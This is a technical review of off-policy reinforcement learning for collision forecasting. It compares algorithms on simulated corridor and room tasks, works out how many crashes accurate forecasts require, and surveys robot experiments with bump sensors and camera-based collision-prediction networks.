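The High Variance Rooms task changes the behaviour policy in four states, where the policy takes one action with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01. A rare action there can have a ratio of 100 instead of 4, which raises the largest product to 2^14 × 25, or 409,600. The error is the average root-mean-square error of the eight forecasts over 50,000 steps.

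| | Collision | Rooms | High Variance Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product of ratios | 16 | 16,384 | 409,600 |
| Emphatic TD(λ) | 0.1 | slightly above 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Off-policy TD(λ), GTD, HTD, TDRC | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Tree Backup, V-trace, ABTD | 0.16 | above 0.14 | 0.2 |

On the Rooms task, Emphatic TD(λ) went from the top tier to last place, and the three algorithms that limit the ratios went from last place to first. Most algorithms now did best with intermediate values of λ, because long traces added a lot of variance.

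Emphatic TD(λ, β) performed better than the original and reached 0.23 on the hardest task. With λ = 0, it did best on that task when β was 0 or 0.2. At β = 0 it is the same as off-policy TD, so it succeeded largely by reducing or removing the emphasis.

Large ratios could plausibly explain these reversals, but they were not the only difference between the tasks. The Rooms task differs from the corridor in its states, features and forecasts. The two Rooms tasks are more alike, but changing the behaviour policy in four states also changed how often the agent visited many other states.

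The ranking also depends on how long the algorithms have to learn. Least-squares calculations from all the data show that, with λ = 0, Emphatic-TD would eventually reach more accurate predictions than off-policy TD on both Rooms tasks. In the 2018 version of the high-variance task, Emphatic-TD and GTD with λ = 0 learned slowly but had the lowest final errors.

Ghiassian and Sutton recommend Tree Backup, V-trace or ABTD where high variance is likely, and Emphatic TD(λ) otherwise. High variance may be the more relevant case for collision forecasts. The corridor has small ratios only because its vehicle drives forward half the time. If a vehicle drives forward only one time in ten, the largest product of ratios is close to the maximum in the Rooms task. Emphatic TD(λ)'s good result in the corridor therefore becomes a less reliable guide as the driving gets safer. Off-policy TD(λ) looks like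 a reasonable default from these results, since it was never more than about 0.03 behind the best algorithm, but it can diverge on other problems.

All three tasks are small simulations with fixed features. Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction in Intelligence*, compared off-policy algorithms on robots.

### The journal version

*Off-Policy Prediction Learning* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton, 2024) brought the three tasks together in a journal article. The main findings about the eleven algorithms stayed the same. The main addition is two methods for adjusting the step size, Step-size Ratchet and Soft Step-size Ratchet.

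According to Ghiassian's thesis, Step-size Ratchet computes κ/(z·x) at each step, where z is the eligibility trace, x is the current features and κ is a constant. If the result is below the current step size, it becomes the new step size, so the step size can fall but never rise. The soft version lets the step size partly recover after a drop. Both are meant to stop a rare, heavily weighted update from pushing the forecast far past its target.

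Both methods sped up learning on the two Rooms tasks when combined with Emphatic-TD, and the soft version learned fastest. They made no difference on the Collision task. F never exceeds about 30 there, so a small constant step size already works well.

### The missing on-policy comparison

None of these experiments tested whether off-policy learning needs fewer collisions. That possibility motivated the 2021 study, but the study couldn't test it because every algorithm learned off-policy from the same crashes.

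The related work does not fill the gap. The 2018 experiments compared off-policy algorithms with each other and with least-squares solutions computed from the same kind of data. The Rooms experiments had no collisions. The thesis added new ways to set the step size, but its Collision experiments used only the coin-tossing vehicle.

A direct test would need a second vehicle that always drives forward and learns on-policy from its own crashes. The test would also have to compare the two learners' errors after the same number of crashes, not steps, because a vehicle that never turns away crashes far more often per step.

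## How many crashes off-policy learning saves

The Collision task is simple enough that we can work out by hand the missing comparison between Ghiassian and Sutton's coin-tossing vehicle and one that always drives forward and learns on-policy.

In 20,000 steps, the coin-tossing vehicle crashes about 286 times. The forward vehicle crashes on every approach, after an average of 6.5 steps, so it crashes about 3,077 times, about eleven times as often.

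That is a large difference, but a parked vehicle would have even fewer crashes and would learn nothing. It is therefore fairer to compare how many crashes each vehicle needs before its forecast reaches a given accuracy.

### Crashes for a given accuracy

Take the forecast for state 5, and start with the simplest off-policy method, which waits until an approach ends and multiplies its outcome by the product of the ratios. Suppose the behaviour policy crashes in a fraction c of approaches, and every crash gets the same weight W. In the corridor, c is 1/16 and W is 16. We can ignore the discount, because it multiplies every outcome by the same known number. After N approaches, the estimate is

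W × (number of crashes) / N

On average this equals Wc, which is the right answer. The number of crashes has a variance of Nc(1 − c), so the standard deviation of the estimate, divided by its average, is √((1 − c)/(Nc)). Call this the relative standard error, ε. An ε of 0.1 means that the estimate is typically off by about 10%. The expected number of crashes is Nc, and solving for it gives

Crashes needed = (1 − c) / ε²

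With this method and an ε of 0.1, the coin-tossing vehicle needs 0.9375/0.01, or about 94 crashes, which take 1,500 approaches. The forward vehicle crashes on every approach, so c is 1 and the formula gives zero. There is no variation to average out, and one crash is enough.

Unequal weights increase the number of crashes needed. Weights are unequal when the behaviour policy is more cautious in some conditions than in others, because the crashes it made less likely get more weight. The formula then becomes (K − c)/ε², where K is the average squared weight of the crashes divided by the square of their average weight. K is 1 if all the weights are equal and larger otherwise. If half of the crashes have three times the weight of the other half, K is 1.25, and a vehicle that rarely crashes needs about 125 crashes instead of 100. If they have ten times the weight, it needs about 167.

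### When driving on is only sometimes fatal

Driving into the corridor wall always causes a crash, but on a road the car in front may move away. Suppose that going forward from state 8 causes a crash only 10% of the time and the approach otherwise ends safely.

For the forward vehicle, c is now 0.1, so it needs 0.9/0.01 = 90 crashes, in 900 approaches. For the coin-tossing vehicle, c is 0.1/16 = 0.00625, so it needs about 99 crashes, in 15,900 approaches. The two vehicles need almost the same number of crashes, but the coin-tossing vehicle has to drive much more to collect them.

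The same pattern appears whenever someone estimates a small probability by counting. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives a formula in which the required sample size is inversely proportional to the probability of the event, so the expected number of events in the sample stays the same however rare they are. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes how the cost of developing vehicles that can handle safety-critical events rises as those events become rarer.

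Mendo and Hernando (2008) provide a more exact check in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*. They study a procedure that repeats a trial until the event has happened r times. The standard unbiased estimate then has a mean squared relative error below 1/(r − 2), whatever the event's probability. Setting this limit to 0.01 gives 102 events, close to the 100 that our formula approaches as c gets small.

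### What bootstrapping adds

The 94 crashes at the wall that always causes a crash result from a crude method, and a better off-policy method avoids them. If each state has its own weight, least-squares TD, which bootstraps, can learn all eight values exactly from one crash, plus one safe step forward from each of the other states. The coin-tossing vehicle first crashes after 16 approaches on average.

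Simpler learning rules may need more crashes, because they move only part of the way towards each new target. With λ = 0 and a step size of 0.1, off-policy TD removes a fifth of the remaining error in state 8 at each crash, so it takes 11 crashes to get within 10%. A step size of 0.5 would remove all the error at once, but the forecast would fluctuate if the outcome at the wall were random.

Weighted importance sampling is another remedy besides bootstrapping. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of approaches. Only approaches that go forward all the way have a weight above zero, so the estimate for state 5 is also exact after one crash.

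None of these methods helps much with the 10% wall. The learner now has to estimate the 10%, and only forward moves from state 8 provide evidence about it. The estimate takes about 900 such moves, and therefore about 90 crashes, whichever vehicle makes them.

| Method, for a 10% error in state 5 | Driving on always causes a crash | Driving on causes a crash 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always forward, averaging outcomes | 1 crash in 1 approach | 90 crashes in 900 approaches |
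| Coin-tossing, reweighting outcomes | 94 crashes in 1,500 approaches | 99 crashes in 15,900 approaches |
| Coin-tossing, bootstrapping with one weight per state | 1 crash in about 16 approaches | 90 crashes in 14,400 approaches |

In the last column, the coin-tossing vehicle takes 63,000 steps to make 14,400 approaches, while the forward vehicle takes 5,850 steps to make 900. The coin-tossing vehicle crashes about one-eleventh as often per step, but it has to drive about eleven times as many steps, so it saves no crashes.

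These figures apply when each state has its own weight. When states share weights, bootstrapping can also converge to a worse forecast, as it did in Ghiassian and Sutton's experiments.

### A lower bound

A better estimator might still improve on 90 crashes. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, derived a limit on how accurate any unbiased off-policy estimate can be. In their bound, variance comes only from outcomes that are still random once the state and action are known. The bound weights this variance more heavily in situations that the behaviour policy rarely produces.

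In the corridor, the only such outcome after state 5 is what happens at the wall. Let q be the chance that the behaviour policy drives all the way from state 5 into the wall, which is 1/16 for the coin-tosser, and let p be the chance that this causes a crash. The bound says that an estimate of p from a single approach has a variance of at least

q × (1/q)² × p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)/q

With N approaches, the squared relative error is therefore at least (1 − p)/(Nqp). But Nqp is the expected number of crashes, so

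Crashes needed ≥ (1 − p) / ε²

The bound does not depend on the behaviour policy's caution, q. For p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is 90 crashes, the same number the table gives for bootstrapping. For p = 1 it is zero, which fits the finding that no crash after the first is needed.

The bound also explains the figures for reweighting. We can split 1 − c into (1 − p) + (p − c). At the 10% wall, 90 of the 99 crashes are due to chance at the wall and about 9 to the vehicle's coin tosses. At the wall that always causes a crash, all 94 are due to the coin tosses. Jiang and Li's estimator, which combines reweighting with a separate estimate of the values, can remove the part due to the coin tosses if that estimate is accurate, but it can't remove the part due to the wall.

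The bound covers only unbiased estimates, and it treats the outcome of each action in each state as a separate unknown. Jiang and Li note that the bound falls when we build in more knowledge about the problem. So to need fewer than 90 crashes at the 10% wall, we have to use outside knowledge, accept some bias or accept a less precise estimate.

### Theory on learning from rare events

One result seems to contradict this. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove that least-squares TD can forecast rare events from records much shorter than the typical time before such an event occurs. They give a self-driving car's crash as an example.

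The method was tested on a process that moves at random along a line of n states and tends to linger at both ends and in the middle. One task was to forecast the chance of reaching the far end before the near end. The data needed grows exponentially with n when averaging complete outcomes, but no faster than n³ with least-squares TD.

The method needs less data, but some of its samples still have to reach the event. The theorem requires the samples to start in every state reasonably often, including the states right next to the event. It also requires a path between any two states with no rare steps. In the test with 20 states, about 1,300 of the 80,000 one-step samples would reach the far end under the test's rules.

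Cheng and Weare also tried drawing starting states in proportion to how often the process naturally visits them. The error then grew exponentially with n, and with 80 states the method usually failed to produce an estimate.

The same is true in a longer corridor. With 20 coin-toss states instead of four, the vehicle would drive all the way into the wall in about one approach in a million. If someone could place it in each of those 20 states equally often, it would do so in about one run in 20. That would save a lot of driving, but a wall with a 10% risk would still require about 90 crashes.

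Cheng and Weare's result is for least-squares TD, but they expect rules that update after every step to converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to happen.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) takes the opposite approach, with an algorithm that learns in a simulator where it can make rare events more common. The algorithm corrects for the change with importance sampling. In one test, a simulated telecommunications network linked ten cities, and each link failed about once every four years. The algorithm settled on a failure about every 54 days, and its forecast converged much faster than ordinary TD's.

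This is a good trade when the events are simulated and harmless, but with real crashes it would cause more of them instead of saving any. The method also assumes that we know the true probability of the event and that the event does not depend on the actions taken. Neither assumption holds for a vehicle learning how dangerous it is to keep driving.

### Where real savings come from

Off-policy learning does offer one saving that on-policy learning can't, because it can use a single crash to inform forecasts about many target policies. Sutton and colleagues were already drawn to it mainly because it can learn many forecasts in parallel. Suppose we want forecasts for ten ways of driving that differ earlier in the corridor but all go forward from state 8. At the 10% wall, learning each forecast from its own crashes would take 900 crashes in total, while an off-policy learner could use the same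 90 for all ten. These crashes wouldn't help with the forecast for a target policy that turns away in state 8, because their ratio would be zero.

On-policy learners can also make the other savings. One comes from having many routes that lead to the same dangerous state. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out how much bootstrapping gains from this when each state has its own value and there is plenty of on-policy data. The ratio of the squared error with bootstrapping to the squared error from averaging complete outcomes equals an average of the share of visits to later, uncertain states that came through the state we are forecasting.

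For the forward vehicle, only a quarter of approaches start in state 1, but all approaches reach state 8. The ratio for state 1 is 1/4, so at the 10% wall a forecast with a 10% error takes 90 crashes instead of 360. Every approach passes through state 5, so its ratio is 1 and no crashes are saved. If 100 corridors led to the same wall, bootstrapping could get all 100 forecasts from 90 crashes, while averaging each corridor separately would take 9,000.

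The gain depends on how we describe the state. Cheikhi and Russo give the example of 100 versions of a web page that all lead to one checkout page. If the state records which version a visitor saw, we can no longer pool the data across versions, and the benefit disappears. But if the earlier path affects the outcome, leaving it out of the state makes the forecast wrong. For example, vehicles might arrive at the wall faster from some corridors than from others, and one shared forecast would then be too low for some vehicles and too high for the rest.

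Function approximation can extend this pooling to similar scenes, such as 100 walls that look alike, but the number of crashes still limits the accuracy. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, studied logistic regression, which computes the probability of an event from a weighted sum of features. When events are rare, the squared error of the fitted weights is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the number of observations. We could therefore discard most of the crash-free records without losing accuracy, as long as the remaining ones still far outnumbered the crashes. Copying the crash records to balance the data adds no information and can make the estimates worse.

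A model of this kind still needs crashes to learn from, but it can apply what it learns to many scenes. How many crashes this saves depends on whether the scenes are alike in the ways that matter for predicting collisions, and we can't determine that from crashes in only one of them.

The vehicle could also learn from signals that come before contact. In the corridor, a proximity sensor could signal arrival in state 8, and the vehicle could learn to forecast that signal without crashing. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses a similar idea for testing. It measures the shortest time-to-collision during a simulated drive, rather than whether the vehicle crashes, and estimates how often this time falls below a safety threshold. Close calls are more common than crashes, so they take less data to learn about. But forecasting crashes from close calls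 requires knowing how often a close call becomes a crash. At our wall, that is the 10% that took 90 crashes to estimate.

Finally, we may not need such an accurate forecast. Because ε is squared in the formula, accepting an error of 50% instead of 10% reduces the 90 crashes to about four. If we want a guarantee, Mendo and Hernando show that 17 events are enough to estimate a probability to within a factor of 1.5 with 90% confidence. No estimate that stops after a fixed number of events can give that guarantee with fewer.

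To decide whether to turn away, a vehicle may only need to know that the risk is above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and we decide in advance to try 20 forward moves from state 8. If the true risk is 10%, we should expect two crashes. A risk of 1% would produce two or more crashes less than 2% of the time, so two crashes would be strong evidence that the vehicle should turn. We still couldn't tell much about whether the risk is 5% or 20%, but the vehicle should turn in either case.

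## Experiments on small robots with bump sensors

Most of the physical experiments on collision forecasts used small robots that could hit a wall without damage. This let researchers test the learning rules on real sensors, but it gave them little reason to limit the number of collisions.

### The Critterbot

Sutton and colleagues ran their 2011 experiments on the Critterbot, a custom-built robot with a comma-shaped frame, three wheels that let it move in any direction, and ten infrared proximity sensors. They built it to withstand long learning experiments, and it could drive into walls for hours without damaging itself or burning out its motors. Their paper is named after their software, Horde, which runs many independent learners on the same stream of sensor data.

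One learner predicted the time to an obstacle, as described earlier. That forecast ends when the infrared reading reaches a threshold, so the robot could learn it without touching the wall. While gathering data, the robot cycled through driving forward, reversing and resting. Each step lasted about 30 milliseconds, so a forecast of 50 steps means about 1.5 seconds.

The learner's only input was the front infrared reading, divided into 26 ranges. Sutton and colleagues compared the learner's predictions with the actual times in three bands of sensor readings, and the two matched well. This was a fairly easy test of off-policy learning because the robot repeatedly drove all the way to the threshold, so the data contained many complete examples of the target policy.

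A second learner predicted how long one wheel would take to stop if the robot braked. It learned the stopping time on carpet, then adjusted when the experimenters suspended the robot in the air and again when they put it on a wooden floor. Sutton and colleagues suggested that a robot could use both predictions to change how it drives, but did not build such a system.

Another experiment tested how much data off-policy learning saves when a robot has many things to learn. Eight learners each tried to find a policy that maximised a different sensor reading, such as the magnetometer or the speed of one wheel. The robot spun in place, choosing randomly between rotating left, rotating right and stopping, with a bias towards repeating its last action. After 100,000 steps, or just under three hours, all eight policies were close to the best possible.

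Learning one such policy on-policy took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight that way would take about 200,000. Off-policy learning took half as many. With four policies, the two methods would have needed the same number of steps. With a hundred, off-policy learning would have needed a twenty-fifth as many, provided that data from the same random spinning worked equally well for all of them. Sharing data between target policies saved only time here, because a robot spinning in place has no collisions to avoid.

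To measure progress, the experimenters occasionally turned learning off and let the robot follow each of the eight policies 30 times, for 250 steps each time. A full round of tests took 60,000 steps, more than half the number used for all the training.

*Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) describes a larger experiment in which testing took up a similar share of the time, half of 7.3 hours. The robot moved randomly around a pen two metres square and learned 795 forecasts of its sensor readings, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three discounts and five target policies. Each policy repeated a single action, such as driving forward. To test the forecasts, the robot stopped learning about every five seconds, followed one of the policies for five seconds and then spent two seconds returning to the centre.

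The forecasts explained a substantial part of the variation in the test outcomes, and none of them diverged, although some had in earlier runs with larger step sizes. White and colleagues also proposed tracking progress without test drives by estimating the projected Bellman error from the second set of weights that GTD(λ) already keeps. They used this estimate while learning about a thousand target policies, far too many to test one by one. But a small projected error does not guarantee an accurate forecast, so the estimate cannot fully replace the tests.

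### Forecasting the bumper signal

*Horde*'s obstacle forecast relied on a sensor that could detect the wall from a distance. Other experiments forecast contact itself.

*Sensory Anticipation of Optical Flow in Mobile Robotics* (2012) used optical flow, the apparent motion of the scene across a camera image, to predict collisions. The software sorted patterns of flow into components. Whenever the robot bumped into something, the software credited the components that had been active in the preceding frames, with less credit for earlier frames. The average credit of the currently active components served as a warning. This warning was highly correlated with a collision in the next two seconds or so, depending on the size of the obstacle. The method did not correct for how the robot was driving, so its forecast was on-policy.

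White's thesis describes two off-policy experiments with the bumper of the iRobot Create. He ran them while the group was still learning how to make gradient-TD methods stable on robots. In the first, the robot faced a wall and drove forward 60% of the time and backward 40% of the time, without turning. It learned to predict bumper contact under the policy "always drive forward", over the 2.5-second horizon described earlier.

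The Create had no sensor that could measure the distance to the wall ahead, so White fed the robot's previous forecast back to it as an input. Of the 134 binary features, 128 encoded this forecast, and the others encoded the bumper, the last action and a constant. The previous forecast and the last action together gave the robot a rough memory of how far away the wall was.

Training took about three minutes, or 360 steps. White did not report the number of collisions, but if the robot chose each step independently and moved equally far in both directions, it would have made new contact with the wall about once every 7.5 steps, or nearly 50 times in all. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can quickly learn to predict contact from off-policy data, at least when contact is common.

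After training, White turned learning off, drove the robot by remote control for about two minutes and watched the forecast. The forecast rose as the robot approached the wall and fell as it backed away, including when he interrupted an approach before contact. He inspected the forecasts by eye because a forecast with a low average error during learning can still behave erratically in new situations. But we cannot tell by eye whether a forecast of 0.6 should have been 0.4.

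In the second experiment, the robot could also rotate, and it learned three forecasts at once, one for the left bumper, one for the right and one covering both. The continuation was 0.5, which gives an average horizon of two steps, or one second, though White gives half a second. A strip of black tape near the wall gave the robot's downward-facing sensors a noisy indication of its orientation.

A person drove the robot by remote control to produce the three minutes of training data, so the behaviour policy's probabilities were unknown. White set the probability of whatever action the driver took to 1, which gave every forward step a ratio of 1 and every other step a ratio of 0. The learner still ignored steps that the target policy would not take, but it gave too much weight to situations where the driver usually went forward. White noted that this biases the result.

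The learner went through the recording five times. In the test, its forecasts were high when the robot faced the wall and low when it faced away, a position absent from the training data. They were imperfect, with values below 1 during a bump and slightly above 0 when the robot faced away. White judged them substantially correct, again by eye.

### The Kobuki

Rafiee and colleagues carried out a much more systematic study with a Kobuki, a wheeled base made for robotics research. The robot wandered around a wooden pen and learned to predict from its camera how soon it would bump into something if it went forward. *Predictive Knowledge in Robots*, Rafiee's 2018 master's thesis from Alberta, describes the same experiment in more detail.

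The forecast had the same form as in White's first experiment, but with a continuation of 0.97, which gives a horizon of about 3 seconds at 0.1 seconds per step. At each step, the robot went forward with probability 0.9 and turned left with probability 0.1. These probabilities were the same everywhere, so the robot did not turn to avoid the walls.

The behaviour policy differs only slightly from the target policy at each step, where going forward has a ratio of 1/0.9, or 1.11. The difference compounds over the length of the forecast. The chance of going forward for 33 steps in a row is 0.9^33, or about 3%, and the product of the ratios over those steps is 32, twice the largest product in the Collision task.

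The input was the red, green and blue values of 50 randomly chosen camera pixels, 150 numbers in all. Rafiee and colleagues converted these into binary features by tile coding, which divides each number's range into intervals and switches on the feature for the interval that contains the number. They used eight overlapping sets of four intervals for each number, which gave 9,600 features, with 1,200 on at any moment. The forecast was a weighted sum of these features.

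This design limits what the forecast can express. Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Two Geometric Input Transformation Methods for Fast Online Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum of separately coded inputs can only add up a separate contribution from each input. The Kobuki's forecast could rise when one pixel was dark and rise further when another was bright, but it could not learn that the combination was dangerous when neither was dangerous alone. Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues found that a neural network on top of the tile coding avoids this limit.

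Rafiee and colleagues compared nine algorithms, including off-policy TD(λ), several Gradient-TD methods and both versions of Emphatic-TD. With λ = 0, most of them ended with similar errors, though GTD(0) learned slightly faster and ended with a slightly lower error. According to the thesis, more runs would be needed to establish whether the differences were statistically significant.

λ had the same effect as in the corridor. Emphatic-TD reached the same final error at every λ, but it needed much smaller step sizes. The other methods improved with longer traces. In the thesis, GTD and ABTD had the lowest errors at λ = 0.95, and ABTD learned faster.

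Emphatic-TD had done much better on the study's other task, forecasting how soon a motor that swung back and forth would reach a given angle. Rafiee and colleagues concluded that Emphatic-TD works better when the behaviour is close to on-policy and Gradient-TD when it is more random. Both behaviour policies departed from their target policies on 10% of steps, but the robot took longer to cross the pen than the motor took to turn, so a departure was more likely to interrupt the crossing. This explanation fits the simulations, where Emphatic-TD lost its lead once the products of ratios became large. But the two tasks also had very different sensors and features, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

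### What it cost to test the forecast

In the corridor, we can calculate the true value of every state and compare the forecasts with it. No one knows the true values for a real pen, so Rafiee and colleagues had to measure outcomes by following the target policy.

While gathering data, the robot had a 1% chance of starting a test at each step. It then drove forward for 100 steps, and the experimenters recorded how soon it hit something. Afterwards it returned to its usual behaviour for 100 to 200 steps, so that the next batch of learning data would not begin wherever the test had ended. They repeated this 150 times in each of 30 runs, for a total of 4,500 test drives.

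| Phase | Average length | Total for 4,500 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering learning data | 100 steps | 12.5 hours |
| Driving straight ahead | 100 steps | 12.5 hours |
| Recovering | 150 steps | 18.8 hours |

The phases add up to about 44 hours, while Rafiee and colleagues put the whole process at about 60 hours. On these figures, less than a third of the driving produced the learning data.

Rafiee chose 100 steps to make sure the robot had enough time to bump into something, so the tests could have caused close to 4,500 collisions, or about one per test. Learning the forecast may take far fewer. A small robot in a wooden pen can withstand that many collisions, but testing this way defeats the purpose of a method meant to learn about collisions without having many of them.

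The number was so high partly because the study compared algorithms. The algorithms learned offline, after the robot had finished driving, so the experimenters could reuse the same tests for every algorithm and setting. Checking a single forecast would take far fewer drives, but even the 150 tests in one run would be unacceptable for a car.

The test drives followed the target policy throughout and contained about as many steps as the learning data. Rafiee and colleagues used them only for testing, but they could also have made the missing on-policy comparison by training an on-policy learner on some of the drives and testing it on the rest. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports how many collisions the learning data contained.

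### Whether the Kobuki avoided collisions

Ghiassian and Sutton wrote in 2021 that the robot in the Kobuki study learned to forecast collisions and also to "turn away from anticipated collisions before they occurred". Neither the 2019 paper nor the thesis supports this. In both, the robot turned left at random with a fixed probability, and the algorithms learned the forecast only after the driving ended, so the forecast could not have influenced the robot's movements.

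In these two works, the Kobuki learned only to turn on the spot until it faced its charging station. It may have avoided collisions in a demonstration that neither work describes, but the published experiment is evidence only about forecasting. The same is true of the Critterbot's obstacle forecast and White's bumper forecasts. Ghiassian and Sutton also cite a robot that did act on its forecast, by switching off its motor when it predicted a stall.

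Much of the later work with GVFs on physical robots addressed problems other than collisions. *A Survey of General Value Functions in Robotics* describes a series of studies on prosthetic arms, and an exoskeleton that predicted its user's next walking mode with about 83% accuracy.

A forecast of contact does not always make avoidance easier to learn. *Move, don't think* (2026) tested this in a simulation where a robot had to dodge a ball. One version of the robot received the ball's true current position, and another also received the ball's future position at the moment of collision. The second version did worse, even though its forecast was perfect. Forecasts from a learned model also slowed learning. All these forecasts gave the ball's position rather than the probability of a collision under a given way of driving, so the result does not carry over directly to GVFs. The experiment was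 also small, with five training runs for each version and a limit of 3,000 steps.

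## Neural networks that predict collisions from camera images

The Kobuki learned to predict collisions for one way of driving, straight ahead, from features its designers had fixed in advance. A second line of work, much of it from the University of California, Berkeley, trains a neural network to predict what would happen under any short sequence of steering commands, so the robot can compare many sequences and choose a safe one. The training is ordinary supervised learning, without importance sampling ratios or eligibility traces.

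### From recorded drives to a safe path

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) developed the method on a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car in *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation*. The car can drive under any policy, even a random one, while it records its camera images, commands and collisions. Software then gives each image a label y_h for each of the next H commands, which is 1 if the car had collided by step h and 0 if it had not.

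The network receives the image and the H commands, and outputs a collision probability p_h for each step. Training adjusts it to minimise the cross-entropy loss, summed over the H steps:

Loss = −Σ [y_h log p_h + (1 − y_h) log(1 − p_h)]

If the car collided, the loss is 0.11 if the network had given a collision a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it had given it 0.1. When the same image and commands only sometimes lead to a collision, the average loss is lowest if p_h equals the share of cases that do. The output is therefore a collision probability for each step, whereas a GVF with a discount combines how likely a collision is with how soon it would happen.

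In simulation, Kahn and colleagues compared this network with one that predicted a discounted sum of rewards. The collision network learned faster and drove better, and training it with a cross-entropy loss instead of a squared-error loss improved it further. They pointed out that labeling each step separately also gives the network the time of the collision.

To drive, the car samples many command sequences, runs each one through the network with the current image, and picks the sequence with the lowest total risk. It carries out only the first command, takes a new image and plans again. This procedure is called model predictive control. The score can also include a goal, as in this cost from Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*:

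Cost = Σ [p_h + α‖a_h − g‖²]

Here a_h is the steering command at step h, g is the desired heading, and α sets how much the heading matters compared with safety. At each step, LaND's planner scored 8,192 sequences and averaged them with weights that rose exponentially with their scores, rather than taking the single best one. It then sampled the next step's candidates around that average.

### Why the ratios cancel

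In the corridor of the Collision task, the coin-tossing vehicle drives forward four times in a row in one of every sixteen visits to state 5. An importance sampling learner gives those visits a weight of 16 and all others a weight of 0. The action-conditioned network instead receives the commands as input, so it can learn a separate prediction for "forward four times". The visits with those commands all have the same importance sampling weight, so applying it would not change their average outcome. They all end in a crash, so the network learns the correct probability, 1.

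We therefore don't need to know how likely the behaviour policy was to choose those commands, but the labels must not include events after the commands end. Otherwise they would partly depend on what the vehicle usually did afterwards. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2018) criticised an earlier method for this reason in *Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors*. That method predicted distant events from only the next action, so it needed on-policy data.

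During the sequence, the behaviour policy must also not react to chance events that the first image did not reveal. Suppose a van parked in front of a car has an even chance of pulling away after the car's first step forward. The driver always takes the first step. If the van leaves, the driver continues. If it stays, the driver continues only one time in ten and hits it.

In 100 approaches, the driver will on average continue safely 50 times and crash 5 times. The training data would contain 55 cases of "forward, forward", and the network would learn a risk of 5/55, or 9%. The true risk for a car committed to both steps is 50%. Importance sampling would give the correct 50%, because each of the five crashes would have a ratio of 10 and each safe drive a ratio of 1.

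This bias does not arise when commands are chosen at random, without using the camera, or when the same commands always have the same result. The bias becomes a serious concern around traffic and pedestrians. In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) tested their robot only in static environments and warned that a robot's interactions with other moving agents could bias the data.

### Missing sequences and short horizons

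Predicting the outcome of a fixed sequence of actions still requires training data that covers the possible sequences. Three steering options over 12 steps give 531,441 sequences, and a network would need to predict the outcome of each from every position. The real-world dataset for Composable Action-Conditioned Predictors (CAPs) had only 158,400 data points, so the network must predict the outcomes of most sequences from similar ones.

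Planning can make prediction errors more harmful, because a planner that searches thousands of action sequences for the lowest predicted risk will tend to choose those whose risk the network has underestimated. One response is to estimate the network's uncertainty and slow down where it is high.

The behaviour policy also matters. If a robot picks a new random turn at every step, the turns mostly cancel out and it drives roughly straight. For BADGR, Kahn and colleagues made each random command resemble the previous one, so that the data contained long turns that a planner might want to use.

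The other problem is that the network predicts nothing beyond the end of the sequence. The 2017 car's network predicted collisions 12 steps, or 3.6 metres, ahead, so a path could be safe for all 12 steps and still lead into a dead end. Planning again at every step helps only if the car still has room to turn or stop.

Kahn and colleagues tried adding an output, trained by bootstrapping, that predicted the lowest average collision risk the car could achieve after the sequence. It made little difference in their simulated hallway, so they left it out on the real car. The CAPs paper lists the short horizon as a limitation and proposes bootstrapping as a remedy. Safety critics, which estimate the chance of failure over a longer period, are trained this way.

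A fixed sequence also can't describe a policy that reacts, such as "drive on, but brake if someone steps out". The network predicts the risk of following the whole plan without reacting, but the robot will replan after one step. The prediction may therefore be too high for a robot that brakes well. A GVF can have a reactive target policy, but then it needs the ratios again.

### Results on real ground robots

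The 2017 car learned to drive along the corridors of an office building from four hours of data. It travelled 52.4 metres on average before a crash, compared with 3.4 metres for a random policy. Double Q-learning, a standard method that uses bootstrapping, averaged 7.2 metres with the same data. The car detected crashes with its motion sensors and backed up by itself, so it needed help only when it flipped over, which happened about every half hour.

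The paper does not give the number of crashes, but we can estimate a range. Four hours at the car's speed of 1.2 metres per second is about 17 kilometres. The random policy would crash about 5,100 times over that distance and the trained one about 330 times. Since the car improved as it collected data, the true number is probably between these two figures.

CAPs extended the method to predict several events at once, including collisions, the car's heading and the share of the image filled by doors. The car drove in the same building for 11 hours, with avoiding collisions as its only goal. Kahn and colleagues then had it follow directions around a 75-metre loop with five intersections, a task it had not practised. It completed four of five laps without a crash, and did equally well when staying near doors was added as a goal. A Q-learning method trained for the same tasks crashed every time,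 after about 5% of the loop. The tests show that the car could handle a new task, but they took place where it had trained, so they don't show whether it could handle a new building.

BADGR used a 17-kilogram outdoor robot that collected 42 hours of data, 34 in an urban area and 8 off-road, or 720,000 data points. In the urban area, the robot reached its goal in all 25 test runs, while a policy that drove straight towards the goal succeeded in 5 of 25.

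A policy using LIDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance, also succeeded in all 25 runs. The network drove more smoothly there than the LIDAR policy but did not have fewer collisions. Off-road, the LIDAR policy sometimes did not move because it treated tall grass as an obstacle, while BADGR had learned from experience that it could drive through some tall grass.

BADGR failed in every trial in one new area. After training on three more hours of data from that area, it succeeded in every trial. A network trained on those three hours alone mostly failed, so the data from other places helped. Pooling data across similar scenes in this way can reduce the number of crashes per place, although Kahn and colleagues did not count the crashes.

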